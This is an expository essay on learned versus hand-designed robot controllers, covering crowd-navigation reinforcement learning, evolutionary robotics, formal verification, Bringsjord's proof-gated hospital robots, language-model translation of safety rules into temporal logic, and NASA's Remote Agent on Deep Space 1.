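# Learned and hand-designed control for intelligent robots: adaptivity and verifiable safety

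## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Every autonomous robot runs a controller, the program that turns its sensor readings into actions. Engineers can write this program as explicit rules or as a model of the robot and its surroundings, or they can have a computer produce it by training on data, by trial and error, or by a search that imitates natural selection. Roboticists have argued for about four decades over which approach produces robots that are both intelligent and safe. Supporters of training and evolution think the real world is too varied for anyone to write the rules down. Others favour explicit design because they think a robot strong enough to hurt someone should come with a proof of what it will not do, and that such a proof requires a controller people can read.

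### One lobby, two controllers

Engineers have used both learned and hand-designed controllers to get robots across a room full of people. In *DRL-VO*, Xie and Dames (2023) compared several controllers for a Turtlebot2, a small wheeled robot with a depth camera, a laser scanner and a top speed of half a metre per second.

One of them was the dynamic window approach, a hand-written planner that mobile robots have used since the 1990s. Many times a second, it lists the speeds and turns that the motors can reach in the next moment. It discards those from which the robot could not brake before hitting something, scores the rest for progress, clearance and speed, and sends the best to the wheels. This is hand-designed deductive control, in which people write explicit rules or models, and actions or guarantees follow from them by logic or mathematics. For instance, an engineer can use the braking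 rule to argue that the robot will not hit a stationary obstacle that its sensors have seen. For people moving through a lobby, the argument needs further assumptions about how they walk. Model predictive control, a closely related method, computes the best short plan from a model of the robot, carries out the first step, and plans again from wherever the robot ended up.

Xie and Dames trained their own controller by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They simulated a university lobby, about 25 by 10 metres, with 34 pedestrians, and repeatedly sent the robot from random starts to random goals. It earned 20 points for arriving and 3.2 for each metre of progress. It lost 20 for coming within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, 20 for taking longer than 25 seconds, and smaller amounts for near approaches and sharp turns. An algorithm adjusted a neural network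 until the score rose, and nobody wrote a rule about when to give way. This is learned control, in which training on data or by trial and error sets the behaviour.

Yet a good deal of hand design went into it. Another reward term used geometry from hand-designed controllers to find, for each pedestrian, the directions of relative motion that would lead to a collision if neither the robot nor the pedestrian changed velocity. These directions form a cone around the line to the pedestrian. Its half-angle β satisfies sin β = (r₁ + r₂)/d, where r₁ and r₂ are the radii of the robot and pedestrian and d is the distance between them. If the radii total half a metre and the distance is two metres, β is about 14 degrees. The robot earned more reward the closer its heading was to the collision-free heading nearest its goal. A network trained without this term had a similar average speed but a much lower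 success rate (the share of runs without a collision) at every crowd size.

With the term, the trained controller balanced collisions against speed better than both the dynamic window planner and earlier learned controllers. The comparison slightly favors it, because Xie and Dames ran the other controllers as published, without tuning, and ran some of the tests in the simulated lobby where their own network was trained. The runs in four other simulated worlds are better evidence, and the network did well there too.

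The reality gap refers to differences between a simulation and the real world that make a controller do worse on the real robot. This network crossed a real hallway, a lobby and an outdoor walkway without retraining. At a 2022 navigation contest in tight, static spaces, it came first in simulation and third on hardware. The lower placing may be due to the reality gap or just to stronger rivals in the hardware round.

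According to *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (2026), engineers have successfully used both learned and classical, hand-designed planners to guide robots through crowds, and the classical ones remain more common because they need little data. Some recent systems combine the two, using a classical planner to choose the route and a trained network to avoid obstacles along it.

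### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Debates about learned and hand-designed controllers often involve three questions at once: how the controller was made, whether it keeps changing after the robot starts work, and whether anyone can check its behaviour.

Learning in service means changing the controller after the robot has gone into use. The lobby network does not do this, because its training ended before the robot encountered any real pedestrians. It still has some adaptivity, which is the ability to keep working when the robot or its surroundings differ from what the designers foresaw. After training with 34 pedestrians, it coped with crowds of other sizes and with rooms it had never entered. A fixed controller can be very adaptive, and a controller that learns in service can have very little adaptivity if it learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing.

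Checking a controller requires a specification, a precise statement of what the robot must always, never or eventually do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system meets its specification. This is possible for some learned controllers and impossible for some hand-designed ones.

*New Approaches to Robotics* (Rodney Brooks, 1991) describes two hand-designed robots that differ on this point. Flakey drove around the ordinary offices of SRI International, a research institute in California. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling formally specified how its sensors, its motors and the world related to one another, and a compiler turned the specification into provably correct real-time programs. Genghis was a six-legged walker 35 centimetres long, which Brooks controlled with 57 small state machines wired together by hand. Successive layers of these machines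 made it stand, walk and adjust to rough ground. Its walking emerged from the interaction between the state machines and the terrain, without a gait derived from a model or an explicit path for its body. The hand-designed Genghis later acquired a mechanism that learned to coordinate its legs from the experience of falling over.

Hand-written code can be hard to verify simply because nobody planned for a proof when writing it. Kathleen Fisher, who led a US defence programme on high-assurance software, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, that proofs are far easier for programs designed for them from the start than for existing programs.

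Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella proved properties of a trained neural network in 2009, using a method Tacchella explained in MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems* (2014). They wanted to show that every input within a permitted range gives an output between two fixed bounds. An exact proof is infeasible in general because of the network's curved functions, so they replaced the network with a coarser version that maps intervals of inputs to intervals wide enough to contain all the real network's outputs. If the coarse version stays within the bounds, the real network does too. If it does not, the checking program returns an offending interval, and the real network is tested on inputs from it. If the real network also breaks the bounds, it needs repair. Otherwise, the coarse version was too imprecise, and the procedure repeats with a finer one. This loop may never end,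 though Tacchella found that a reasonable number of rounds was often enough.

The method guarantees only that the network's output stays within its bounds. It does not show what rule each neuron follows, and the networks were small, with a single hidden layer. Still, it produced a proof about learned networks. Diana Spears went further and verified robot plans that change during operation, re-checking them after each change.

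### The case for giving up hand design

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, argued that designing robot controllers by hand becomes "prohibitively difficult" as the robots grow more complex, because the designer must consider how each added module might interact with all the others and with the world. Ten modules form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, not counting larger groups. They thought robotics was already near the limit of what a planner could compute or an inspired designer could hold in mind.

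Their alternative was an evolutionary method, a search that varies a population of candidate controllers and keeps those that score best. They bred neural networks for a simulated wheeled robot with six touch sensors, using 40 networks in each of 50 generations. In one experiment, the score was the area enclosed by the robot's path among walls and pillars. Early generations sat still or ran into things, while later ones drove straight in open space and turned away from obstacles. Each candidate ran several times. Scoring by the average of these runs produced networks that did well on average but very badly on their worst run, whereas scoring by the worst run brought average and worst performance close together. The robustness of an evolved controller therefore depends on how a person defines the score.

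One of the winning networks had many tangled feedback loops, and Harvey and colleagues compared it to a bowl of spaghetti. They could interpret it through the behaviour it produced, and they noted that the score did not penalise unnecessary links.

The experiment is weak evidence for the large claim. Hand-wired robots could also wander without getting stuck, and Brooks's earlier robot Allen already avoided furniture and moving people. All the results came from simulation, which Harvey and colleagues were only starting to calibrate against the physical machine. They showed that evolution can produce a simple working controller, but only predicted that hand design would soon reach its limits.

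Brooks instead criticized the use of a central model of the world. The standard example was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (later SRI) built around 1970. A computer turned its camera images into statements of formal logic, and a planning program derived a sequence of actions from them. Brooks wrote that Shakey worked only because its builders had carefully engineered its rooms, with bare floors, even lighting, painted blocks and dark skirting boards that made the edge of the floor easy to find. Twenty years later, no mobile robot had matched its whole performance in an ordinary office. Robots in that tradition sensed, updated the model, planned and then acted, and one pass through these steps could take one to five minutes or more. Brooks held that a complete internal model is impossible to obtain and that a robot can act competently without one.

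Brooks extended the doubt to proofs. A sonar that performs well on a test bench behaves differently in a cluttered room, where the pulse glances off one surface and returns from another. Such effects influence what the robot does and are very hard to model, so Brooks argued that proving correctness in an abstract model "may be somewhat meaningless". This argument applies to Flakey's proofs as much as to Shakey's plans, but it does not support learning, since most of the robots Brooks offered instead were hand-wired. Brooks also reported the criticism that the new approach was unprincipled and would not scale, and admitted that nobody had yet found a good way to compare the two approaches.

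### The case for keeping it

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for MIRI in 2013, summarizes the opposite view. Testing a system from the outside gives people some confidence in it. If they can also inspect its workings, they can check it in more ways, including by proof. Logic-based systems are usually easier to inspect than statistical ones, but engineers use statistical ones more widely.

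Muehlhauser drew this view from earlier writers. Julia Galliers wrote in 1988 that stating a theory as logical axioms lets readers examine it, find its contradictions and trace what follows from what. Sebastian Nusser explained in 2009 that safety engineers distrust neural networks, even those that score well on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that they will work on every possible input. Melanie Mitchell observed that evolved programs often contain so much irrelevant material that finding the working core by hand is sometimes almost impossible, a description that fits the Sussex spaghetti.

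Muehlhauser left open whether logical systems are more transparent than probabilistic ones. A logical system with 200 rules may be clearer than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but with 100,000 of each, the network could be clearer. Some apparent transparency may also come mostly from the software people use to inspect a system rather than from the underlying method. These doubts matter more for robots than for textbook examples because a useful robot tends to need many rules.

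The most damaging objection came from John Fox, who favoured formal methods. He pointed out in 1993 that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards the system will meet in use. A robot works in an open environment, where unpredictable events will occur and nobody can list all the relevant factors. Cost also limits how much can be proved. Jonathan Bowen and Michael Hinchey noted in 1995 that even in CICS, an IBM transaction system often cited as a triumph of formal methods, those methods had been applied to only about a tenth of the code. They advised being "as formal as possible, but not more formal".

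Fox's objection applies to training too. Whoever builds the simulator and writes the reward also has to guess what the robot will meet, and the network learns nothing about a hazard that is missing from both. The disagreement is over which kind of controller fails more gracefully when the guess is wrong, and who will know beforehand that the guess might be wrong.

### Tested or proved

Trust in a controller can rest on its record. Andras, Esterle and colleagues, in *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, call this inductive trust: people trust a machine because it has behaved as they expected before, in their own experience or in that of others they believe. But a new machine has no record, and a controller that learns in service has the same problem each time it changes, because its record is of an earlier version. Deductive trust rests on a proof and can exist before the robot has moved. Selmer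 Bringsjord's proposal for hospital robots that may act only on a proof is an extreme example.

Statistical testing has an advantage over proof because, as *Certified Control* (2021) argues, it is independent of the design process and so does not depend on the designers' beliefs. But that independence also means a test cannot use the structure of the design or target its weakest points, which makes testing a poor way to show that a catastrophe is nearly impossible. Engineers show that a skyscraper will stand by analyzing the forces on it, not by testing skyscrapers.

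Sources disagree about how deductive such arguments are in practice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes traditional engineering as mainly deductive and holds that AI also needs statistical and inductive reasoning. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) finds that steps in current safety arguments are often inductive, meaning that the evidence supports the conclusion but does not guarantee it. It calls for reasoning "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". A safety argument for any robot needs some inductive reasoning, because a proof concerns a model, and only measurement can show that the motors, the floor and the people behave as modelled.

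### Never and eventually

Proofs about robots also differ in the kind of property they establish. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions of safety and liveness properties. They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Any beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. They proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

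For the lobby robot, "never drive into a person" is a safety property and "eventually reach the far door" is a liveness property. "Reach the door within 25 seconds" is also a safety property, because once the deadline has passed, nothing the robot does can undo the failure. One proves a safety property by finding a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and a liveness property by finding a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of floor tiles left to cross.

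A robot can avoid driving into anyone by never moving. In crowd navigation this is known as the freezing robot problem, in which the planner classes every path forward as unsafe and the robot halts. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) adds that performance suffers well before the robot stops. It cites one study in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots froze only at 0.55. Xie and Dames's most crowded lobby had 55 pedestrians on about 250 square metres, or about 0.22 per square metre if the space taken up by furniture is ignored. Their results therefore reach only the lower edge of the range where crowds become hard to navigate.

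The same tension affects the safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and changes it when it would break a safety condition. Xie and Dames cite a team that did something similar for groups of robots, using a trained network to drive until a collision is imminent and then a hand-written rule to avoid it. Such a filter can provably guarantee that a robot with a learned controller never breaks the safety condition. It cannot guarantee that the robot eventually completes its task, and it can prevent completion if it intervenes too often.

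### What to ask of each robot

Robots as different as a spacecraft and a walking machine can be compared on four questions: what the robot could do, how it coped with unforeseen conditions, what anyone proved about it, and what assumptions the proof, or failing that the test, depended on. For example, the trained lobby controller guided a robot through three real spaces at no more than half a metre per second. It coped with crowd sizes and rooms that were not in its training. Xie and Dames list no proof among their contributions. Their simulation relied on the assumption that pedestrians move out of a robot's way.

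## Hospital robots that may act only on a proof

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots in hospitals and other places where a wrong action could kill should perform an action only after a program has proved it permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. A deontic logic adds symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. Most safety rules for machines instead list forbidden actions and allow everything else. Under the proposal, a robot may not take an action that nobody has thought about, because there is no proof that the action is permissible.

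The proposal requires robots to take only permissible actions and to perform every relevant obligatory action, except where obligations tie or conflict. The first condition is a safety property, and the second rules out a robot that stays harmless by doing nothing. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a proof that robots would meet both conditions, and did not think a record of successful trials was enough.

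### From an ethical code to a permitted action

People first choose an ethical code. The method is neutral between moral theories and would allow a mixture, such as a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a duty-based rule for mercy killing. The code also has to classify particular medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.

Someone then translates the code from English into formulas of a logic with an exact grammar and rules of inference. They add general truths unrelated to ethics, for example that if one moment is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, the first is later than the third. They also add facts about the robot's workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan.

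An automated theorem prover searches for a derivation of the statement from this collection. A second program, the model finder, looks for a situation in which all the premises hold and the statement is false. If it finds one, no proof exists. When the software cannot determine whether a proof exists, the robots suspend the action and consult human overseers, who investigate with the same tools. The overseers must be able to read the proofs, so Bringsjord and colleagues chose natural deduction, which resembles the way mathematicians argue on paper. Many provers use a style that is faster to automate, but almost nobody can follow their output.

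### Two robots in intensive care

The worked example takes place in an imaginary hospital in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, who needs a very costly drug. R1 could end life support without authorization to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and R2 could delay the pain relief to save the hospital money.

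The logic, which the philosopher John Horty devised and Yuko Murakami later supplied with axioms, can express that a particular robot ought to see to something, and that it does see to it. Four candidate codes give the robots different duties:

| Code | Duty of R1 | Duty of R2 | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None stated | No |
| O | None stated | Do not delay pain relief | No |
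| J* | End life support | Delay pain relief | No |
| O* | Do not end life support | Do not delay pain relief | Yes |

Bringsjord and colleagues also ranked the four possible outcomes. In the best, both patients get their care. Delaying only the pain relief is bad, ending only the life support is worse, and doing both is worst. The overseers use the prover to check whether the best outcome follows from each code.

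Under O*, it does. O* contains O, under which R2 ought not to delay the drug, and adds that R1 ought not to end life support. A further premise is that the robots carry out obligations of a strict kind. Both robots therefore refrain, and the outcome rule gives that combination the best label.

J and J* fail because they require R1 to end life support, which excludes the best outcome. O requires nothing wrong, so a test for forbidden commands alone would have passed it. It fails because it does not mention R1 at all, so the prover cannot rule out that R1 kills its patient.

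The example has only two yes-or-no choices, and a reader can settle it by looking at the table. It leaves out doses, the passage of time and any doubt about either patient's condition. People had already ranked the outcomes, so the proof shows that O* matches their ranking but leaves open whether the ranking is right. The proof also assumes that the robots do what they are obligated to do, and on a real robot that assumption would have to cover the software, the pumps and the grippers. The reasoning is sound and easy to reproduce. Bringsjord and colleagues implemented it and explained how readers could check it with any standard prover. But they also noted that even Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, that a robot may not harm a human being, needs a more expressive logic than the example uses.

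### When someone has already broken a duty

The two conditions describe robots that always behave well, but they don't cover people who sometimes behave badly. Bringsjord and colleagues raised this problem themselves, using a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. They adapted it to a hospital and expressed it in standard deontic logic, the simplest logic of obligation.

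○P means "it ought to be that P", and ¬ means "not". The derivation uses two axioms. The first is that if ○(P → Q), then ○P → ○Q, so if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, its consequent is too. The second is that if ○P, then not ○¬P, which excludes conflicting obligations. The letter s stands for "Jones performs the lifesaving surgery", and t stands for "Jones tells the patient he is going to perform it".

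1. ○s. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. ○(s → t). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → ○¬t. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. He does not perform it.
5. ○s → ○t, from line 2 by the first axiom.
6. ○t, from lines 1 and 5. He ought to tell the patient.
7. ○¬t, from lines 3 and 4. He ought not to tell the patient.
8. ¬○¬t, from line 6 by the second axiom. This contradicts line 7.

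The first four lines describe an ordinary situation in which a surgeon fails to turn up and the hospital has sensible rules about what to tell the patient. Yet the logic derives a contradiction from them, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A prover working from these premises could derive that any action is permissible, including ending another patient's life support, so requiring a proof would no longer restrict the robot once the surgeon had failed to turn up.

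In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues were still adapting logics that avoid this result. Such logics now run in robot simulations. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) used defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another and breaking a duty can trigger a back-up duty. Jones's duties would become "perform the surgery, or failing that, do not say that you will." Chisholm's paradox is therefore an objection to standard deontic logic, and a much weaker objection to governing robots by deduction.

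### Whether the symbols match the room

A prover does not check whether its premises are true. If they include "the patient has had her medication", it derives valid conclusions from that sentence even if no nurse has brought the tablets. Waldner and colleagues measured the effects of this limitation.

In the simulation, a robot arm pushed a nine-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 centimetres wide. A rule barred the cube from the centre cell until the robot had earned a permit by pushing it to a check-in cell. The planner's only inputs were a camera image and the state of the arm. A trained neural network predicted the result of each possible push, a second trained component computed the cube's position from that prediction, and the planner discarded pushes that would put the cube in a forbidden place.

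Over 400 runs, this robot followed the law 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as when the same planner ran without the law. When Waldner and colleagues replaced the perceived position with the true one from the simulator, and kept the rules and planner the same, the figure rose to 93%. The average error in the predicted position was 3.1 centimetres, but for one push in a hundred it reached 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell.

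The same errors triggered the back-up duty when the first duty had not been broken. The back-up duty required the robot to move the cube out of the centre cell if it had entered illegally. It came into force 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. Adding a safety margin of four centimetres around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%. The margin is an estimate of the typical perception error, and comes from measurement rather than from the logic.

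Perception is only part of the difficulty. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Briggs imagined a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. It is trivial to write a reasoner that applies this one rule perfectly. The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. But if it is told to stand in front of that tower and then go straight ahead, it drives through the cans, because nobody gave it a formula linking forward motion to falling towers.

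A programmer can add that formula, but will need others because the red tower may be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower may topple onto it. Each new ability, such as throwing things, adds more consequences to write down. Even if the programmer included them all, the robot would have to work through a vast number of inferences before every move. This is the frame problem as the philosopher Daniel Dennett presented it. A machine must find the consequences that matter without missing any or getting lost among the rest. In the intensive care ward, a rule against ending life support would not stop R1 from unplugging the device at socket four on request, unless another formula connected that socket to the ventilator.

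Briggs then considered an operator who lies. In one version, the robot believes the operator's claim that its camera is faulty and the red tower is green. In the next, it trusts its camera but accepts a false story that the owner has given the tower away. In a third, it stops believing anything the operator says after one improper command, which makes it useless to an honest person who mixed up two towers. Briggs concluded that an ethical robot also has to infer what people believe and intend. These are thought experiments without measured failure rates, and Briggs saw no reason in principle why engineers could not solve the problems. But they show that a correct ethical reasoner can be only a small part of what a robot needs to behave correctly.

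### How fast, and for which robots

Bringsjord and colleagues anticipated the objection that proofs take too long. They replied that the code, the general truths and the facts about the workplace would total no more than about four million formulas, and that provers in 2006 could already answer questions about that many formulas quickly enough.

However, the number of formulas doesn't reliably indicate how hard a proof will be. No program can decide for every formula of first-order logic (the ordinary logic of "all" and "some") whether it has a proof, so a prover can run forever even with a short list of axioms. The logic in the hospital example doesn't have this problem, but Bringsjord and colleagues thought that real codes would need richer logics. They planned to encode these in first-order logic and admitted that proofs there would be slow.

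Later timings are encouraging for small problems. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) simulated a system that decides whether a gun may fire. On a laptop, their prover took less than a second to show that the system must lock a mass shooter's rifle, and three seconds to show that it must not lock the gun of a police officer trying to stop the attack. They called both simulations simple, and in the second they left out one condition of the moral principle because reasoning about that condition was too hard. Both proofs also depend on premises about what the armed person intends, and Briggs's robots had great trouble working out intentions. In the grid experiment, a legal verdict took 16.6 milliseconds while the planner spent 12.5 seconds on each push, so logic is not the bottleneck for a rulebook of about ten rules.

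To gain speed, the programme has also proposed a design with several layers, described in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019). A fast, shallow layer first decides whether a situation calls for ethical reasoning. If it does, a second layer looks for a similar past case, and the system uses a slow, powerful prover only when that search gives no confident answer. The robot can therefore act without a new proof, so its safety depends partly on how well the first two layers classify situations, which has to be tested.

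If R2 halts in intensive care until a human rules on the pain relief, the patient goes without it in the meantime, and code O* forbids that delay. The method works best where waiting is harmless. On a ward at night, the designers would also have to prove that the overseers would answer soon enough.

Bringsjord and colleagues readily acknowledged that their method is limited in generality. It cannot regulate a robot for which people are unable to formulate an ethical code, and they recommended that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations if experts cannot state the governing principles in clear English. This restriction on what to build is defensible, but it does little for a robot whose code is easy to state and whose surroundings are hard to describe, as with the soda cans.

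In 2016 Bringsjord and a co-author argued that carmakers should hire logicians. They reasoned that an intelligent car has to improvise, which makes it autonomous, and that it can also do great harm. They concluded that carmakers need formally verified code, software that people can inspect, machines that can justify their actions, and ethical limits built into the operating system rather than into an add-on module that someone could remove. One of their examples of improvisation was how Bringsjord got down an icy hill in Troy, New York, by repeatedly steering into the kerb and the snowbank to stop his car from gathering speed.

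They also held that machine learning, which they called shallow, cannot supply this kind of problem solving, but their support for this claim is weak. They assumed the conclusion by defining the relevant creativity as beyond such techniques. Their main examples were the human driver on the hill and an imaginary robot that fails to use a screwdriver to complete an electric circuit. The case for limits in the operating system is stronger, because a prohibition there can block a plan that no designer foresaw, whatever program produced it.

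### Language models as translators

In 2006 people had to translate the code into logic by hand, and Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that one could not simply give a robot Asimov's laws and tell it to conform. RoboGuard, a system described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), now allows something close to this. A designer writes rules such as "do not harm humans" in plain English and lists the robot's functions. While the robot works, a language model uses the robot's current map of places and objects to turn each rule into formulas of linear temporal logic, a notation for "always", "eventually" and "until". The formulas name actual places, so a general rule about harm can become an order never to enter a particular region.

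A second language model plans the robot's actions, and a conventional algorithm checks each plan against the formulas, replacing any plan that violates them with one that doesn't. This reverses the 2016 argument, because the learned model improvises within limits set by logic. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. They also noted that the robot is safe only if the formulas capture what the designer meant by safety.

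Translation accuracy depends heavily on the method. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build each formula piece by piece. At every step it queries the model several times and keeps every answer that passes a confidence threshold set using examples with known translations. If more than one answer remains, it queries a second model, and if that does not settle it, a person chooses. On delivery tasks for a robot with four skills, this method reached success rates such as 99% and rarely needed the person. Its guarantee is statistical, covers instructions of the same kind as the examples, and assumes that the person chooses correctly.

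With less support, a strong general model did much worse. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples, and 48% of its formulas were not equivalent to the reference answer, against about 2% for a much smaller model trained for the task. Some of the 48% reflects benchmark conventions that were not available to the model. Agreement between repeated attempts did not reliably indicate success, since 37.5% of the translations that came out the same every time were wrong.

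Wang and colleagues therefore added a check that can refuse to pass a formula on. A model translates the formula back into English, and the check considers both how well the translation matches the original instruction and how well repeated attempts agree. On the hardest set of spatial instructions, refusing about 23% of the inputs cut the wrong formulas that got through from 30.9% to 8.8% of all inputs. This may be a useful improvement for a warehouse robot, but for one that controls life support it falls far short of the certainty that the 2006 proposal was meant to provide.

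The machine cannot fix some errors, because the English has more than one meaning. In the benchmark, 114 instructions appeared with conflicting reference formulas. Everyday rules for care robots have the same problem. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a healthcare robot that should open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. If a translator treats each "unless" as "or", the robot is excused from opening the curtains when either exception holds under one reading, and only when both hold under another. The rule was meant to let distress override the exception for undress, which neither reading does. The remedy is to put the exceptions in a fixed order and state what the robot does in each case.

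Other tools check the rules for conflicts before the robot goes into use. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents one for lawyers, ethicists and philosophers, who write the rules in a language close to English. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) applies such checks to ALMI, a robot that helps older people at home, to find pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together. A language model can then help the experts understand and repair a conflict, as in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025). This is a smaller task than writing the rules, and safer, because the experts can run the checker again on the repaired set.

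Even a correct formula must still be translated into positions and distances. In the grid experiment, the rule about the centre cell could apply to the cube's midpoint or its whole area, and to its entire path or only where it came to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs under each reading, and compliance with the rule ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%. They recommend that drafters specify the exact measurement they intend for every robot rule.

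## A spacecraft run by logical planning: NASA's Remote Agent

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent controlled a real spacecraft, the probe Deep Space 1. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the program. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) describes it as the first significant AI software to fly in space and puts its time in control at about 48 hours over two periods. Like the hospital robots, which existed only as a worked example, Remote Agent derived its actions from hand-written models, and no part of it learned. The models described how the probe's parts behave and which operations are allowed, and general-purpose search programs used them to work out what to do.

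Operators normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. If something breaks outside a critical phase, the spacecraft usually enters a safe state and waits for help from the ground. Remote Agent received goals rather than timed commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two for this flight: to spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's position from pictures of asteroids, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection, could shut Remote Agent off.

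### Planner, executive and diagnosis

The planner, one of Remote Agent's three parts, turned goals into a schedule, using a model that listed what must happen before, during and after each activity. For example, the engine had to be in standby immediately before and after thrusting, the probe had to point in a constant direction while thrusting, and thrusting used 2,416 watts. The planner began with a plan containing only the probe's current state and the goals, then added whatever the model required, such as a turn towards an asteroid before photographing it. When it reached a contradiction, it went back and tried another choice. A finished plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

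The executive broke each activity down into commands and ran many tasks at once. A task that needed the camera on locked that condition in a table. If the condition later failed, the executive interrupted the task and tried to restore the condition.

The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. For each type of component, engineers had written a small state machine that listed its normal and failed modes and what each mode implied for the sensors. A power switch could be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or "unknown". Livingstone tracked the executive's commands and predicted what the sensors should read. When the actual readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that would explain them all, and then for the commands that would restore what the executive needed with the least effort. In this approach, called model-based diagnosis, engineers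 describe how each part behaves and the program derives the explanation and the repair, so nobody has to write a rule for every symptom.

### A camera that would not switch off

The team could not count on a real failure during the test, so they simulated faults by feeding Remote Agent false readings. One of these faults affected the camera's power switch:

1. The plan required the camera to go off after a round of navigation pictures, and the executive set about switching it off.
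2. Livingstone predicted that the switch would read "off", but the readings still showed it on.
3. Livingstone searched for an explanation. The switch could have failed, but so could a sensor, because engineers had modelled sensors as parts that break. If the position sensor and the current sensor both indicate power, a stuck switch explains the readings with one failure, while faulty sensors would require two. Other things being equal, the search prefers the switch.
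4. Livingstone recommended further attempts. When these failed too, it classed the switch as permanently stuck.
5. The executive discarded the rest of the plan, put the probe into standby and sent the planner the new state of the spacecraft.
6. The planner produced a new plan for the remaining goals, with the camera left on.

This simulated fault also had a practical use. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains that project managers had decided two months earlier that the camera must stay on because of concerns about temperature. The fault lasted for the whole run, so Remote Agent could never turn the camera off.

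Another simulated fault was a thruster valve stuck closed. Livingstone inferred from an error in the probe's orientation that one of two valves had stuck. It could not determine which, but recommended a control mode that would work in either case. JPL reports that Remote Agent responded correctly to all four simulated faults.

Nobody had written the replacement plan in advance, so Remote Agent was adaptive without learning anything. But it could adapt only within the limits of what its models could express. The "unknown" mode covered any behaviour that matched none of the listed modes, so Livingstone could detect a failure nobody had foreseen. However, the model did not specify how a part would behave in that mode, so Remote Agent could do little except work around the part. Engineers left some failures out of the models, including the loss of a main power line, which they considered too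 unlikely and too catastrophic to be worth diagnosing.

A real fault occurred on the last day of the experiment, when a reading about the ion engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent. The models covered broken valves, switches and sensors, but not lost messages, so Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state became wrong, though this did no harm. Bernard and colleagues had known about this weakness and judged it out of scope, although resending the readings at intervals would have fixed it. The four successes did not test Remote Agent against faults like this one, because the team had chosen those four faults knowing that the models covered them.

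### Checking every ordering

The executive's tasks ran concurrently, and some errors in concurrent programs appear only when steps from different tasks happen in a particular order. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Testers see only a few of these orders and usually cannot choose which ones.

Model checking covers all of these orderings. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) explains that a model checker explores every state that a model of the system can reach, looking for one that violates a stated property. This is feasible because many orderings lead to the same state, which the checker needs to explore only once. The two ten-step tasks have 121 combinations of positions (11 × 11). If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds for the model. If it finds one, the checker prints the sequence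 of steps that led there. The main obstacle is the growth in the number of states. Five ten-step tasks have 161,051 combinations of positions, and each variable in the program can multiply that number further.

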